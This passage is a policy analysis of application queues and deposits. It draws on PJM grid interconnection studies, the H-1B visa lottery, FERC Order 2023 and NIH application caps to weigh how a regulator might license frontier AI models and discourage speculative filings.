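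Shared costs can turn one withdrawal into several. Suppose five plants of equal size together need a $100 million upgrade, at $20 million each. One loses its land and withdraws, so the other four owe $25 million each. One of them cannot afford more than $24 million and leaves, which raises the bill for the remaining three to about $33 million each. If another drops out at that price, the last two owe $50 million each and may well give up too. Engineers have to recalculate after each withdrawal, in what is called a restudy cascade.

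A withdrawal can also help those who stay. If the existing line can carry four plants but not five, the first withdrawal makes the upgrade unnecessary and the other four save $20 million each.

Repeated work lengthens the wait in the same way as extra filings. Let *r* be the share of reviews that the agency has to redo. If each repeat takes as long as a first review and goes to the back of the line, the formula becomes

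average time in the system = 1 / (capacity × (1 − *r*) − arrivals).

If the agency can complete ten reviews a month and receives seven filings, redoing one review in five raises the average time to a decision from ten days to a month, the same increase that two speculative filings a month caused. If it has to redo three in ten, the queue keeps growing, even though every applicant is sincere.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026) tests whether cascades happen. It covers PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States, which serves 67 million people. Johnston, Liu and Yang collected 7,492 engineering studies by hand, covering 4,174 connection requests from 2008 to 2020. PJM normally gave each project up to three studies in sequence, and the project could leave the queue at any point.

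When a project withdrew from a group sharing the cost of an upgrade, the researchers found no detectable change in what the others had to pay or in their likelihood of leaving, even though the conditions for a cascade of withdrawals were present. By the second study, 59 per cent of projects shared the cost of an upgrade, and PJM revised that study for 22 per cent of projects. A second-study estimate above $100,000 per megawatt raised the chance of withdrawal by 17 percentage points, against an average of 47 per cent.

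This evidence against cascades has limits. Johnston and colleagues could identify every member of the group for only 29 per cent of the projects that shared costs, and their test of cost changes covers 206 projects. They call the estimates suggestive because a rise in the shared cost may have caused the first withdrawal. An average near zero could also hide jumps in cost for some groups and falls for others. They attribute the result to PJM's practice of sharing costs within small groups, so a larger group with a single expensive upgrade might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that cascades were not the main reason the PJM queue was slow.

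Grid operators have since begun to study projects in large groups and to expect withdrawals. In one PJM group, 306 projects entered the first round of studies, 216 the second and 130 the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). Across the three rounds, engineers completed five studies for each project that reached the third.

### What slowed the PJM queue

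Congestion explains more of the delay. PJM aimed to deliver the second study in four months and the third in six, but they took 11 and 15 months on average. Johnston and colleagues compared projects that had waited equally long but had different numbers of projects ahead of them. With 10 per cent more projects ahead, the chance of receiving the third study in a given quarter was 12.7 per cent lower, and the chance of receiving the second was 2.7 per cent lower. They could treat this relationship as causal because PJM, not the developer, decided when each study arrived.

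Holding a place in the queue cost little compared with building the project. For a project of median size, 20 megawatts, the three deposits came to $72,000, while building it as a solar or wind farm would cost about $30 million. A developer that withdrew got the deposits back, minus 10 per cent and the cost of any studies already under way.

To find out what might have helped, the researchers built a model in which each developer decides after every study whether to stay in the queue, based on what it has learned about its costs and how long it expects to wait. They fitted the model to the behaviour of projects that entered from 2012 to 2020, then changed the rules in the model and simulated how developers would respond.

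Increasing the rate at which PJM delivered studies by 50 per cent raised the capacity that developers eventually completed from 60 to 79 gigawatts and cut the average time in the queue from ten quarters to eight. Fees had much less effect. The researchers tried an entry fee of $20,000 per megawatt, or $400,000 for the median project, which was close to what PJM was then considering for new applicants. If PJM kept the money, completed capacity fell by 0.3 per cent. If it refunded projects that finished, capacity rose by 0.5 per cent. If it also divided the fees from withdrawn projects among those that finished, capacity rose by 3.2 per cent, mainly because this subsidised finishing. None of the three versions shortened the average wait.

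Fees fell short because they deterred developers with small or marginal projects, which would have left early or needed fewer than three studies and so would not have held up the queue for long. The projects that took the most engineering time were the valuable ones, whose owners were willing to wait and pay. An August 2024 draft of the same paper (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2024) had found instead that an entry fee could increase completed capacity by reducing congestion. The newer version, with its revised model, is the better guide, but the change shows how much the result depends on assumptions about who would leave.

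The model assumes that each potential project gets one chance to enter the queue and otherwise disappears. Developers therefore cannot respond to a long queue by filing sooner, so the model leaves out the self-fulfilling, speculative rush to file early. In the simulation, faster studies slightly increased the number of entrants because they made connection more attractive. In a queue where many applicants were holding places for later, faster reviews might reduce filings instead.

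### Which causes would carry over to frontier AI

The problem of too little capacity would carry over most directly to AI models. Any agency that has to test models before release will have limited staff and time, and the formula applies to language models just as it does to power plants. Faster reviews would help most when the agency was busiest. At nine filings a month, raising capacity from ten reviews a month to eleven would halve the average time to a decision.

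The disappointing result for fees is less certain to hold for frontier models. PJM's weakest projects tended to leave before they had used much engineering time. If a frontier model goes through one long review instead of three stages, a speculative application that reaches the front of the line could take as much time as a sincere one, and deterring it would free a whole review. The researchers could also treat projects as independent because, among projects with a traceable owner, the largest developer they identified owned only 4.5 per cent. Filings by about five leading AI companies would not be independent. But a fee would have to be far larger to deter one of those companies than to deter the owner of a small solar farm.

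Restudies should be much rarer for AI models. A tester can find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon without knowing whether another company is still in line. If one developer withdrew, everyone behind it would move up and nobody else's results would change. The agency would lose only the time it had already spent on the withdrawn application, which would be almost none if the review had not begun.

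Restudies would return if the law made approvals depend on a shared limit. Suppose Congress capped the total computing power that companies could use for frontier training in a year, and the agency rejected one plan because earlier applicants had used up the allowance. If one of them then withdrew, the agency would have to reopen the rejected plan. A standard based on added risk could have a similar effect. A developer might argue that its model would give attackers little they could not get from a rival's model due out the same month. If the rival withdrew, that argument would fail and reviewers would have to study the developer's model again.

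Test results can also go out of date while an application waits, because people find new ways around a model's safeguards and new tools can make the model more capable than it was when the developer measured it. Suppose an agency accepted test results for only 60 days after filing. Under the simple model, fewer than one application in 300 would wait longer than that at seven filings a month, but about one in seven would at nine a month. If each of those needed a full new review, the workload would exceed the agency's capacity, and the queue would grow even without more speculative filings. A slow AI queue could therefore cause restudies even though its applicants did not depend on one another.

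Developers may also change a model during its review. Some changes will have nothing to do with safety, but others will repair flaws that the reviewers found. If every change sent the application to the back of the line, a developer would have a reason to leave such a flaw alone and hope to pass, but a developer who could make any change without losing its place could swap in a different model.

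## What counts as one application: developer, training run, model or update

A developer that changes its model during a review may need to file a new application, depending on what the law licenses. Lawmakers could license the company, the training run, the finished model or each significant change to it. Their choice can multiply the number of filings by forty, even if no developer changes its plans.

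### Four units and the queues they produce

A developer licence covers a company. Officials examine its security, staff and safety procedures, and a company that passes may build and release models under those procedures until the licence runs out. A training-run licence covers one planned run, and the developer applies before training starts. A model licence covers one finished model, and the developer applies before release. If the law also requires a licence for material changes, the developer must apply again whenever it alters a released model enough to affect the risks.

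Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model receives ten updates. The table shows what this would mean for the agency in the earlier examples, which can complete ten reviews a month.

| What the law licenses | Filings a year | Average time from filing to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, renewed yearly | 5 | 3.1 days |
| Each training run or released model | 20 | 3.6 days |
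| Each update | 200 | Never settles |

Training runs and released models share a row only because every run in the example ends in a release. If some runs failed, requiring a licence for each training run would produce more filings than requiring one for each release.

The table also assumes that reviews take three days on average, whatever their subject. To keep up with 200 updates a year, the agency would have to average less than 1.8 days on each. Reviewing a whole company would surely take longer than three days, but with five companies the agency could spend more than two months on each before it fell behind. In practice, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

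The units also differ in how easily a company can hold a place in the queue that it may not need. A company applies for a developer licence only once, so it can't add a filing for each doubtful project. Training-run licences leave the most room for speculation because a company needs only a plan to apply. A company that applies to update a released model already has the model and has usually made the change, so nearly all of those filings would be sincere. They could still overwhelm the agency, and a withdrawal fee would do little to reduce them.

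An agency could cut the number of filings by letting one application cover a whole family of models, but a developer could then use its place in line for any model in that family. Suppose a developer has four independent projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of producing a model it wants to release. A filing for any one of them would be speculative. A single filing for all four would have a 76 per cent chance of being used, so it would no longer be speculative, but reviewers would not know which model to test.

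### Why a model is harder to count than a drug

A drug regulator licenses a molecule. The law helps define when a molecule is new, and everyone who takes the drug takes the same substance. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) include an identifiable product among the conditions that make drug-style approval workable. By drug-style approval, they mean a system in which the regulator requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. They doubt that frontier AI is yet an identifiable product in this sense.

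One of their reasons is that nobody has a clear measure of the risk an AI system poses, so any legal definition is likely to catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Another is that companies further down the supply chain can change what a system can do after the developer has released the underlying model. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, or build it into scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Conversely, a developer may train a new model so similar to its last one that a regulator might not treat it as new.

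Carpenter and Ezell's argument implies a very wide range for the number of applications, though they give no estimate. If a regulator treated near-copies as one product, the 20 models in the example might count as ten. If it treated every customer's fine-tuned version as a new product, and each model had 100 such customers, it would receive 2,000 applications a year from companies that mostly did not train the original model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies often lack the expertise, money and inside information to test a system as thoroughly as its developer could, so each application would contain less evidence.

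Reviewers would have to spend time comparing versions of a model even if the law clearly defined what counts as one application. A drug regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. An AI regulator that receives an incident report about one version of a model has to work out whether the finding applies to the others. If it can show that ten versions behave alike, one review may be enough for all of them.

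A failed drug left on a shelf poses little danger, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier than release and cover large training runs, some later modifications or the data centres where developers train and store models. Each extra stage would add filings. Requiring approval for both the run and the release would turn the 20 filings in the example into 40, and a developer might have to wait twice for the same model.

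The argument does not show that approval can't work, and its authors say so. The original developers are few and well known, and their large training runs use enough computing power for data-centre operators to notice, so the argument is weakest for them. It is strongest for later modifications, where the number of filings could also grow fastest.

### Where current proposals draw the line

The American proposals that define these terms in detail all use more than one unit. They sort companies by size, then apply some duties to the company and others to each model.

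In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) uses thresholds for training compute, revenue and research spending to decide which companies the rules cover. A covered company would publish a risk report at least every six months and certify once a year that it had followed its own safety framework. Five covered companies would therefore produce at least 15 documents a year, however many models they released.

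A company would also have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, for two kinds of release. The first is a model that is "materially more capable" in biological weapons, offensive hacking, escape from human control or automated research than any covered model the company has deployed before. The second is a release with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. A cheaper, less capable model with the same safeguards would need no card, which should keep the number of cards down.

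The comparison with earlier models leaves a gap. A developer that improved its model in ten small steps might never release a version materially more capable than the one before, even if the tenth was far more capable than the first. The six-monthly risk report should reveal the change, but perhaps months after the release. A licensing law could close the gap by requiring each version to be compared with the last one officials reviewed.

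The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a higher compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. A company therefore could not avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

The bill divides developers by what they earned and spent over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies together. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, it must pay a fee and file a yearly statement of its owners, offices and contacts. This resembles a developer licence in form, but the statement contains nothing for officials to judge. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least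 $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed auditor.

The developer must publish a report for each model that is new or has a "substantial modification", either before or at release. The report needs no answer, so it creates no queue. But if Congress later turned the report into an application, the meaning of "substantial modification" would strongly affect how long developers waited.

The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the model's weights, letting users fine-tune it and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, because a developer may not know whether a change calls for a risk assessment until it has started one. It also concerns deployment, but the bill's rule for counting compute treats fine-tuning and other additional training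 as substantial modifications. It is therefore unclear whether a developer that retrains a model and offers it in exactly the same way has made a substantial modification, a new model or neither.

The bill separately uses a similar-sounding term, "material modification", for a significant change to the company's written safety framework, which the company must justify publicly within 30 days. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for both terms.

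An earlier discussion draft covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue and required a report on any new frontier model, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary lists both kinds of modification among the terms to be defined but does not define them. By July the sponsors had lowered the revenue threshold to $50 million and added the spending test, so the bill would cover a start-up that spends heavily before it earns much revenue.

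### China registers services

China already has an approval list, and its unit is the service that the public uses. According to Carvao, China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China's algorithm and model registries.

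Whether a service must file depends on its potential to influence the public. A small company could therefore have to file for a modest chatbot, and several of the services filed could run on the same model. The number of filings should grow with the number of public AI products, which will be much larger than the number of frontier developers. An American law that also counted applications by service would probably produce a longer queue than one that licensed frontier models, even if it required less of each applicant.

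Carvao stresses that the Chinese system serves information control as well as safety, so its reviewers look for different things than they would in a review for safety alone. A list of services that have passed is also poor evidence about a queue, because outsiders can't measure waiting times without knowing when each provider filed and how many others gave up or are still waiting.

### What developers do near the line

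When a law is vague about what requires a new filing, cautious developers file just in case. Under the FRONTIER Act this would do little harm, because an unnecessary report would not delay anyone else. Under a licensing law, unnecessary applications would make everyone wait longer.

Suppose the law requires a license for new models and material changes. Of the 200 updates a year in the example, 20 are clearly material, 140 clearly are not, and developers are unsure about the other 40. If developers file only for the 20 new models and the 20 clearly material updates, the agency receives 40 applications a year and answers in four and a half days on average. If they also file for all 40 uncertain updates, the average doubles to nine days, even though every applicant is sincere. Most of the extra reviews may turn out to have been unnecessary.

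Some developers might save up ten changes and file them in one application. The agency would receive fewer applications, but each would take longer to review, and a repair to a safety flaw might have to wait until the other changes were ready.

A precise compute threshold removes the doubt but lets developers plan training runs to stay below it. A company that planned a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could trim it by 5 per cent and fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model. It could also train a large model, then use that model's answers to train a smaller one. The definition does not mention the compute spent on the larger model.

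Models built just under the compute threshold are not a problem if the threshold is set correctly, since its purpose is to exempt safer models. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. Anthropic expects that developers may need less compute over time to train a dangerous model, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so increasingly capable models could fall below it each year. A company that wanted to lead the field would probably still have to exceed it, so the models just below it would mostly be cheaper secondary products.

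A regulator could reduce protective filings by publishing a list of changes that never need approval and answering questions about the rest within days. That would take some staff time, but much less than 40 unnecessary reviews.

### A test of counting: the H-1B visa lottery

The American lottery for skilled-worker visas shows what can happen when an agency changes what it counts. Employers use H-1B visas to hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. Congress limits most new H-1B visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. When demand exceeds these limits, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) selects by lottery. Employers used to submit a full, often bulky, petition before the draw. Since 2020 they have first registered each worker online, for a fee that was originally $10, and then filed petitions only for the workers selected.

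Registrations for the H-1B visa lottery rose from about 269,000 in the first online round to about 759,000 in the fourth, held in March 2023 for fiscal year 2024. Registrations for workers who had more than one made up 10 per cent of the first total and 54 per cent of the fourth, according to USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Initial Registration Period Updates* (2023). The agency suspected that some employers had worked together to improve a worker's chances, though several employers may sincerely want the same person.

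They had good reason to try. In the first draw of 2023, the agency selected about 15 per cent of registrations. If each registration had an independent chance, a worker with four would have had about a 47 per cent chance of selection, for an extra $30 in fees.

In February 2024, DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* changed the H-1B lottery to select people instead of registrations, so a worker with ten registrations had the same chance as a worker with one. The registration fee stayed at $10 for the lottery that March and rose to $215 for the next. The table gives USCIS's figures for the lotteries before and after both changes. The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from NDTV's *Days of Abusing H-1B Visas Over*, which quotes the agency.

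| Fiscal year of visa | What the draw counted | Fee | Registrations | People registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Registrations | $10 | 758,994 | About 446,000 |
| 2025 | People | $10 | 470,342 | About 442,000 |
| 2026 | People | $215 | 343,981 | No more than 343,981 |
| 2027 | People, weighted by wage | $215 | 211,600 | No more than 211,600 |

Registrations fell by 38 per cent when the counting rule changed, but the number of people registered hardly changed. The average number of registrations per person dropped from 1.70 to 1.06 (USCIS, 2024), and registrations beyond each person's first fell from about 313,000 to 28,000. The number of employers also stayed about the same, at just over 50,000, so a collapse in demand cannot explain the fall.

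The fee cannot explain it either, because the fee had not yet risen. But USCIS was also investigating fraud, denying and revoking petitions, and referring cases for prosecution, and it credits both the investigations and the new rule. The figures don't separate the two, but the rule had the more direct effect because it removed the advantage of a second registration for all employers, honest or not.

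The next fall, of 27 per cent, came mostly from employers registering fewer people. Removing every remaining duplicate would have cut registrations only to about 442,000. They fell to 344,000, so employers must have registered at least 98,000 fewer people. The higher fee may have deterred employers with a weak interest. At the previous year's odds, it came to about $830 for each worker selected, which is little to an employer that intends to pay a graduate's salary. But a poorer job market could have had the same effect, and the totals do not show which workers would have taken up a visa.

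The fall for 2027 is even weaker evidence about counting or the $215 fee, because several rules had changed at once. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker in the highest of four wage bands gets four entries in the draw and a worker in the lowest gets one. Employers also faced a $100,000 charge for workers hired from abroad, as Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) notes. In August 2026, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a charge of $103,265 on every petition under the cap. Employers would pay it only after winning the draw, so it would make winning less valuable without making entry more expensive.

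The counting rule worked partly because a person is easy to identify and can use only one visa. When USCIS ignored a second registration for the same worker, that worker didn't lose a visa they could have used. An AI regulator could similarly ignore duplicate applications for trivial variants of one model, if it could recognize them. Duplicates wouldn't help a developer in a queue ordered strictly by date, but they might help in a lottery, or if the agency took filings from each company in turn.

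Companies are easier to identify than models, especially if the law counts affiliates together, as the FRONTIER Act does. A regulator could therefore allow each developer one place in line, however many models it had. That would stop companies from filling the queue with doubtful projects, but a developer with four finished models would have to hold three back. Most of the extra registrations in the visa lottery did not represent additional workers, whereas a frontier developer's second application may well be for a second model that it intends to release.

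## Deposits, fees and penalties for withdrawing

Instead of limiting the number of applications, a regulator can make doubtful ones expensive with four kinds of payment. A fee is nonrefundable and pays for the review, like the drug company fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers. A deposit is money that the regulator holds and returns if the applicant meets stated conditions. A withdrawal penalty pays for the harm that an applicant does to others by leaving. A bond is a guarantee from a third party, usually a bank or an insurer, to pay the regulator if the applicant breaks its promise. American satellite operators post such bonds.

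A fee should match the cost of the review, and a withdrawal penalty should match the harm that withdrawing causes other applicants. A deposit meant to discourage speculation has to be large compared with what a place in the queue is worth to an applicant who probably won't use it.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit *D* that a developer loses if it does not use its approval enters the calculation in the same way as the withdrawal charge considered earlier. With *p* again the chance of use, *V* the value of a place in line and *c* the cost of filing, it pays to file only if

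*p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Rearranging gives the deposit at which the developer just breaks even:

*D* = (*p* × *V* − *c*) / (1 − *p*).

In the earlier example, a place in the queue is worth $20 million and filing costs $100,000. A developer with a 5 per cent chance of using the approval breaks even at a deposit of about $0.95 million, and one with an 80 per cent chance breaks even at $79.5 million. Any deposit between those figures would deter the first developer and keep the second in the queue. The table also includes a place worth $2 billion.

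| Chance of using the approval | Break-even deposit, $20 million place | Break-even deposit, $2 billion place |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.95 million | $105 million |
| 50% | $19.8 million | $2 billion |
| 80% | $79.5 million | $8 billion |

No flat sum suits both a place worth $2 billion and one worth $20 million. If the sum were $1 million, a developer with a one in 1,800 chance of using the $2 billion place would still file. A sum of $105 million would deter a developer with an 80 per cent chance of using the $20 million place.

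To deter every speculative applicant, including one with a 49 per cent chance of going ahead, the regulator would have to set the deposit at about the value of a place in the queue. Smaller deposits will remove the least likely projects but leave many with a 30 or 40 per cent chance.

The deposit can be smaller if the queue is short. If the $20 million is the cost of a month's wait and the wait falls to ten days, the place is worth about $6.7 million, and a deposit of $250,000 is enough to deter the 5 per cent developer.

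The formula assumes that a developer loses its deposit whenever it fails to use the approval. If it lost the deposit only by formally withdrawing, a developer that had abandoned its project would do better to stay in the queue, and reviewers would waste time on an approval it would never use.

### What Order 2023 charges power plants

FERC's Order 2023 deals with that loophole. Bracewell's *FERC Finalizes Interconnection Queue Reforms* explains that a developer can owe a withdrawal penalty even if it signs a connection agreement and then never starts operating the plant. The order also requires a non-refundable $5,000 application fee, a deposit towards the cost of the engineering studies, and a "commercial readiness deposit" that grows from one stage to the next, according to *Order No. 2023* by Skucas, Thompson and colleagues (2024).

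The table shows the readiness deposit for a 100-megawatt plant that would pay a $150,000 study deposit and $10 million for its share of new grid equipment.

| Stage | How the operator calculates the deposit | Total readiness deposit held |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the first group study | Twice the study deposit | $300,000 |
| Restudy of the group | 5% of upgrade costs | $500,000 |
| Detailed study of the plant's own connection | 10% of upgrade costs | $1 million |
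| Signing the agreement | 20% of upgrade costs | $2 million |

Withdrawal penalties also rise by stage, from twice the cost of the studies to 20 per cent of upgrade costs. According to Troutman Pepper's *Summary of FERC Order No. 2023-A on Generator Interconnections* (2024), FERC clarified in a follow-up order that penalties cannot exceed what the operator has collected from the withdrawing developer.

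A developer can leave without penalty during a 60-day period before the first study, when the operator publishes where the other plants in the group would be. After that, it pays no penalty if its departure has no material effect on the cost or timing of other projects. It is also exempt if its own estimated costs rise by 25 per cent between group studies, or by more than 100 per cent between the last group study and the detailed one.

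Clean-energy developers challenged the 100 per cent threshold in court, arguing that it undermined the cost certainty the order was supposed to provide. The court upheld the threshold in *Advanced Energy United v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (FindLaw), ruling that FERC reasonably set a higher threshold for later withdrawals because they do more damage. In one of FERC's examples, a late withdrawal moved $9 million in costs onto the remaining projects, even after they had received a share of the penalty. The court did not find that 100 per cent would work better than the 50 per cent that developers had suggested.

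### PJM's readiness deposits

PJM uses its own deposit scheme, which FERC has accepted in place of the standard one. Its current rules require a study deposit of $75,000 to $400,000, of which 10 per cent is non-refundable, and a first readiness deposit of $4,000 per megawatt, according to Stoel Rives' *FERC Accepts PJM's Interconnection Queue Reform*. After the first study, the developer raises the readiness deposit to 10 per cent of its estimated upgrade costs, according to a PJM filing to FERC (2026). The payments listed in the filing for two projects show that a third instalment, after the second study, brings the total to 20 per cent.

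PJM holds the deposits of developers that leave too late until every project in the group has signed or withdrawn. It then spends the money on shared equipment that the withdrawals have left underfunded, and refunds any surplus. Developers therefore lose more when their departures cost others more, but they cannot know how much they will lose when they decide to leave.

In 2026 FERC also approved an expedited interconnection track at PJM for up to ten large projects a year. Applicants must post a readiness deposit of $15,000 per megawatt and a study deposit of $500,000, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). The higher deposit fits the formula because a place on a fast track with few places is worth more to hold.

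### The 2026 dispute over rising costs

PJM refunds all of a project's readiness deposits if the project withdraws after a sharp rise in its upgrade costs. The costs must have risen by at least 25 per cent and by more than $10,000 per megawatt between the first and second studies, or by at least 35 per cent and by more than $25,000 per megawatt between the second and third. PJM then makes a final calculation to account for projects that left after the third study, but a rise at that point does not qualify for a refund.

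That final calculation caught out two solar projects in North Carolina, Gaston and Bethel.

| Date of estimate | Gaston's upgrade costs (23 MW) | Bethel's upgrade costs (70 MW) | Refund for leaving because costs rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $34.6 million | $12.9 million | No earlier estimate to compare |
| December 2024 | $51.6 million | $20.5 million | Yes, for both |
| September 2025 | $9.1 million | $24.6 million | No, for either |
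| December 2025 | $16.0 million | $38.9 million | No, the last exit had closed |

By September 2025 the developers had lodged $10.3 million for Gaston and $4.1 million for Bethel. After other projects left the group, PJM divided their costs among those that remained, and the cost estimates rose by 75 per cent for Gaston and 58 per cent for Bethel. The developers would have qualified for refunds if rises of that size had come one study earlier. They withdrew both projects and asked FERC to order refunds and give developers another chance to withdraw without penalty.

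PJM replied that the companies could have left with refunds after the second study but chose to stay. It also warned that free exits at the last stage could set off repeated withdrawals and restudies. FERC denied the complaint on 21 May 2026, finding that the companies had understood the risk, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies Complaint Against PJM's Transition Cycle No. 1 Process* (2026). The companies asked for a rehearing in June, and PJM (2026) opposed the request in July.

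PJM had warned developers in its manual that costs could rise after the last exit. But Gaston's case shows a weakness in how PJM sets deposits. PJM based the project's deposit on an estimate of $51.6 million for upgrades, and the next estimate was only $9.1 million. The developer therefore risked losing up to $10.3 million by leaving, more than the new estimated cost of the upgrades. A deposit that large could keep even a doubtful project in the queue.

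Five weeks earlier, FERC had refused to refund $44.1 million to Murphy and Bells, two other solar projects from the same parent company. They had withdrawn after the government shortened the tax credits they depended on. The parent argued that it had acted in good faith and that nobody could have been relying on the forfeited money. FERC's *Order Denying Waiver Request* (2026) bases the refusal on the harm to other developers, who still had to pay for 20 pieces of grid equipment that the two projects had been due to help fund. A refund would have added tens of millions of dollars to their bills. Two commissioners wrote separately that a financial commitment that "evaporates when circumstances shift" is not a commitment.

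These deposits are hardest to defend where a developer can learn its costs only by applying. Developers hold places in the queue to learn those costs, according to *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), by the renewable energy group ACORE. In March 2026, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, expressed concern that the developer RWE had spent heavily on several rounds of study before discovering large unexpected costs. The commission still rejected RWE's complaint, Utility Dive reported. RWE had already withdrawn, and PJM had refunded part of RWE's readiness deposits (PJM, 2025).

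### What an AI deposit should depend on

Grid operators can scale deposits by a plant's size and the cost of connecting it. An AI regulator could scale them by the cost of the review, the computing power used in training, or the developer's revenue. For example, it could charge $1 million per application to match the review cost, $1 million for every 10²⁵ training operations, or 0.1 per cent of yearly revenue.

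The table applies each rule to three invented projects and shows how likely the applicant must be to use the approval for filing to break even. The screening formula gives this probability as (*c* + *D*) / (*V* + *D*), where the filing cost *c* is again $100,000.

| Project | Value of a place | Deposit by review cost | Deposit by compute | Deposit by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's model: 10²⁶ operations, $50 million revenue | $200 million | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.07% |
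| Large developer's minor model: 10²⁵ operations, $20 billion revenue | $20 million | 5.2% | 5.2% | 50% |
| Large developer's flagship: 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion revenue | $2 billion | 0.06% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

A deposit based on review cost would hardly discourage anyone from filing for a flagship model whose release was doubtful. A deposit based on revenue would deter a large developer from filing for a minor model with a 40 per cent chance of release, but would let a start-up file for a model with almost no chance. Such a deposit reflects what the company can afford rather than the value of a place in the queue, which depends on the project.

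Compute works best as the basis for the deposit in this example only because the example assumes that a place in the queue gains value in proportion to compute. In reality, a developer might train an equally valuable model with less compute and so pay a smaller deposit. The regulator could check how much compute the developer had used before granting a release licence, but for a training licence it would have to rely on the developer's plan and demand a further payment if the run turned out larger. A sensible arrangement would combine a fee that covers the review with a separate deposit based on compute.

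### When a developer should get its money back

Refunding a power project that withdraws can leave others to pay its costs, but an AI developer's withdrawal would usually waste only the time reviewers had already spent on its application. The regulator could therefore let developers withdraw for free until a week or two before the review.

This would let companies hold places cheaply for a while. Some would, and the line would look longer than it was, which could push others into filing early. But before reviewers spent time on a model, the company would have to decide whether to risk its deposit. A small non-refundable fee would discourage the most casual filings.

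The regulator should still want some developers to withdraw after a review has started. Suppose a company discovers halfway through that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. If withdrawing would lose it $100 million, it has a strong reason to continue and hope that reviewers miss the problem. The regulator could refund the deposit if the company abandoned the model and handed over the test results that revealed the danger. A speculator with only a plan would have no such results and so could not claim the refund.

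Officials should also offer refunds when they change the requirements. If they demanded expensive new safeguards after a developer had filed, the developer would be in a position similar to Gaston's, except that no other applicant would have to pay for the refund. As in Order 2023, the rule could set in advance how large the extra cost must be to qualify for a refund.

Broader refunds for sincere failure would make the deposit a weaker deterrent, because almost any developer can claim that a training run had disappointing results. If the regulator accepted that excuse half the time, it would have to double the deposit in the $20 million example, to about $1.9 million, to deter the 5 per cent developer. Sincere developers whose explanations it rejected would then lose twice as much.

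### Would deposits entrench the richest developers?

Critics can object that deposits favour companies with plenty of cash, even when others have better projects. A start-up that is 95 per cent sure of using its approval expects to lose only $5 million of a $100 million deposit, but it has to find the whole $100 million and leave it idle until it releases the model. A company with $20 billion in revenue could do this easily, while the start-up might have to cancel a training run.

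Evidence from PJM gives this objection some support. In simulations by Johnston and colleagues, entry fees mostly deterred small or marginal projects, while valuable projects stayed and continued to take up engineers' time. The objection is weaker for the largest AI training runs, since a company that can pay for one has already raised a lot of money. It is much stronger if the law also requires approval for modified models, which smaller companies often make.

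A bond could reduce the cash a start-up needs. If a bank charged 2 per cent a year to guarantee the $100 million deposit, the start-up would pay $2 million a year. But a bank that doubted the start-up's finances might demand collateral for most of the guarantee, and the start-up would again have to raise most of the money. Refunding applicants who fail in good faith would not solve this either, because the start-up would still need the full deposit up front.

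Reduced deposits for small firms would help more directly. But a large developer could file its doubtful projects through small companies, much as speculators in the cellular lotteries used telephone companies that existed only on paper. To prevent this, the regulator could count affiliates together, as the FRONTIER Act does, and forbid the transfer of approvals. It could also allow each small firm only one discounted application at a time, since a doubtful filing from a start-up can take as long to review as one from a large company.

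### Limits that do not depend on wealth

A cap on applications, unlike a fee, does not favour wealthier applicants. After AI tools made grant proposals easier to write, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, starting on 25 September 2025. The cap covers most kinds of grant and counts new proposals, renewals and resubmissions. In its notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the agency reported that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. It also said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI.

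Cheaper drafting makes it worthwhile to file applications that are less likely to be used, especially when there is no deposit. Under the screening formula, filing for a $20 million place without a deposit pays if the chance of using it exceeds *c* / *V*, or 0.5 per cent at a filing cost of $100,000. If AI cut that cost to $10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.05 per cent. With a deposit of $0.95 million, it would fall only from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent. Cheaper drafting would therefore weaken screening less for a regulator that relied on deposits. But NIH could hardly ask scientists for large deposits when they were applying because they needed money.

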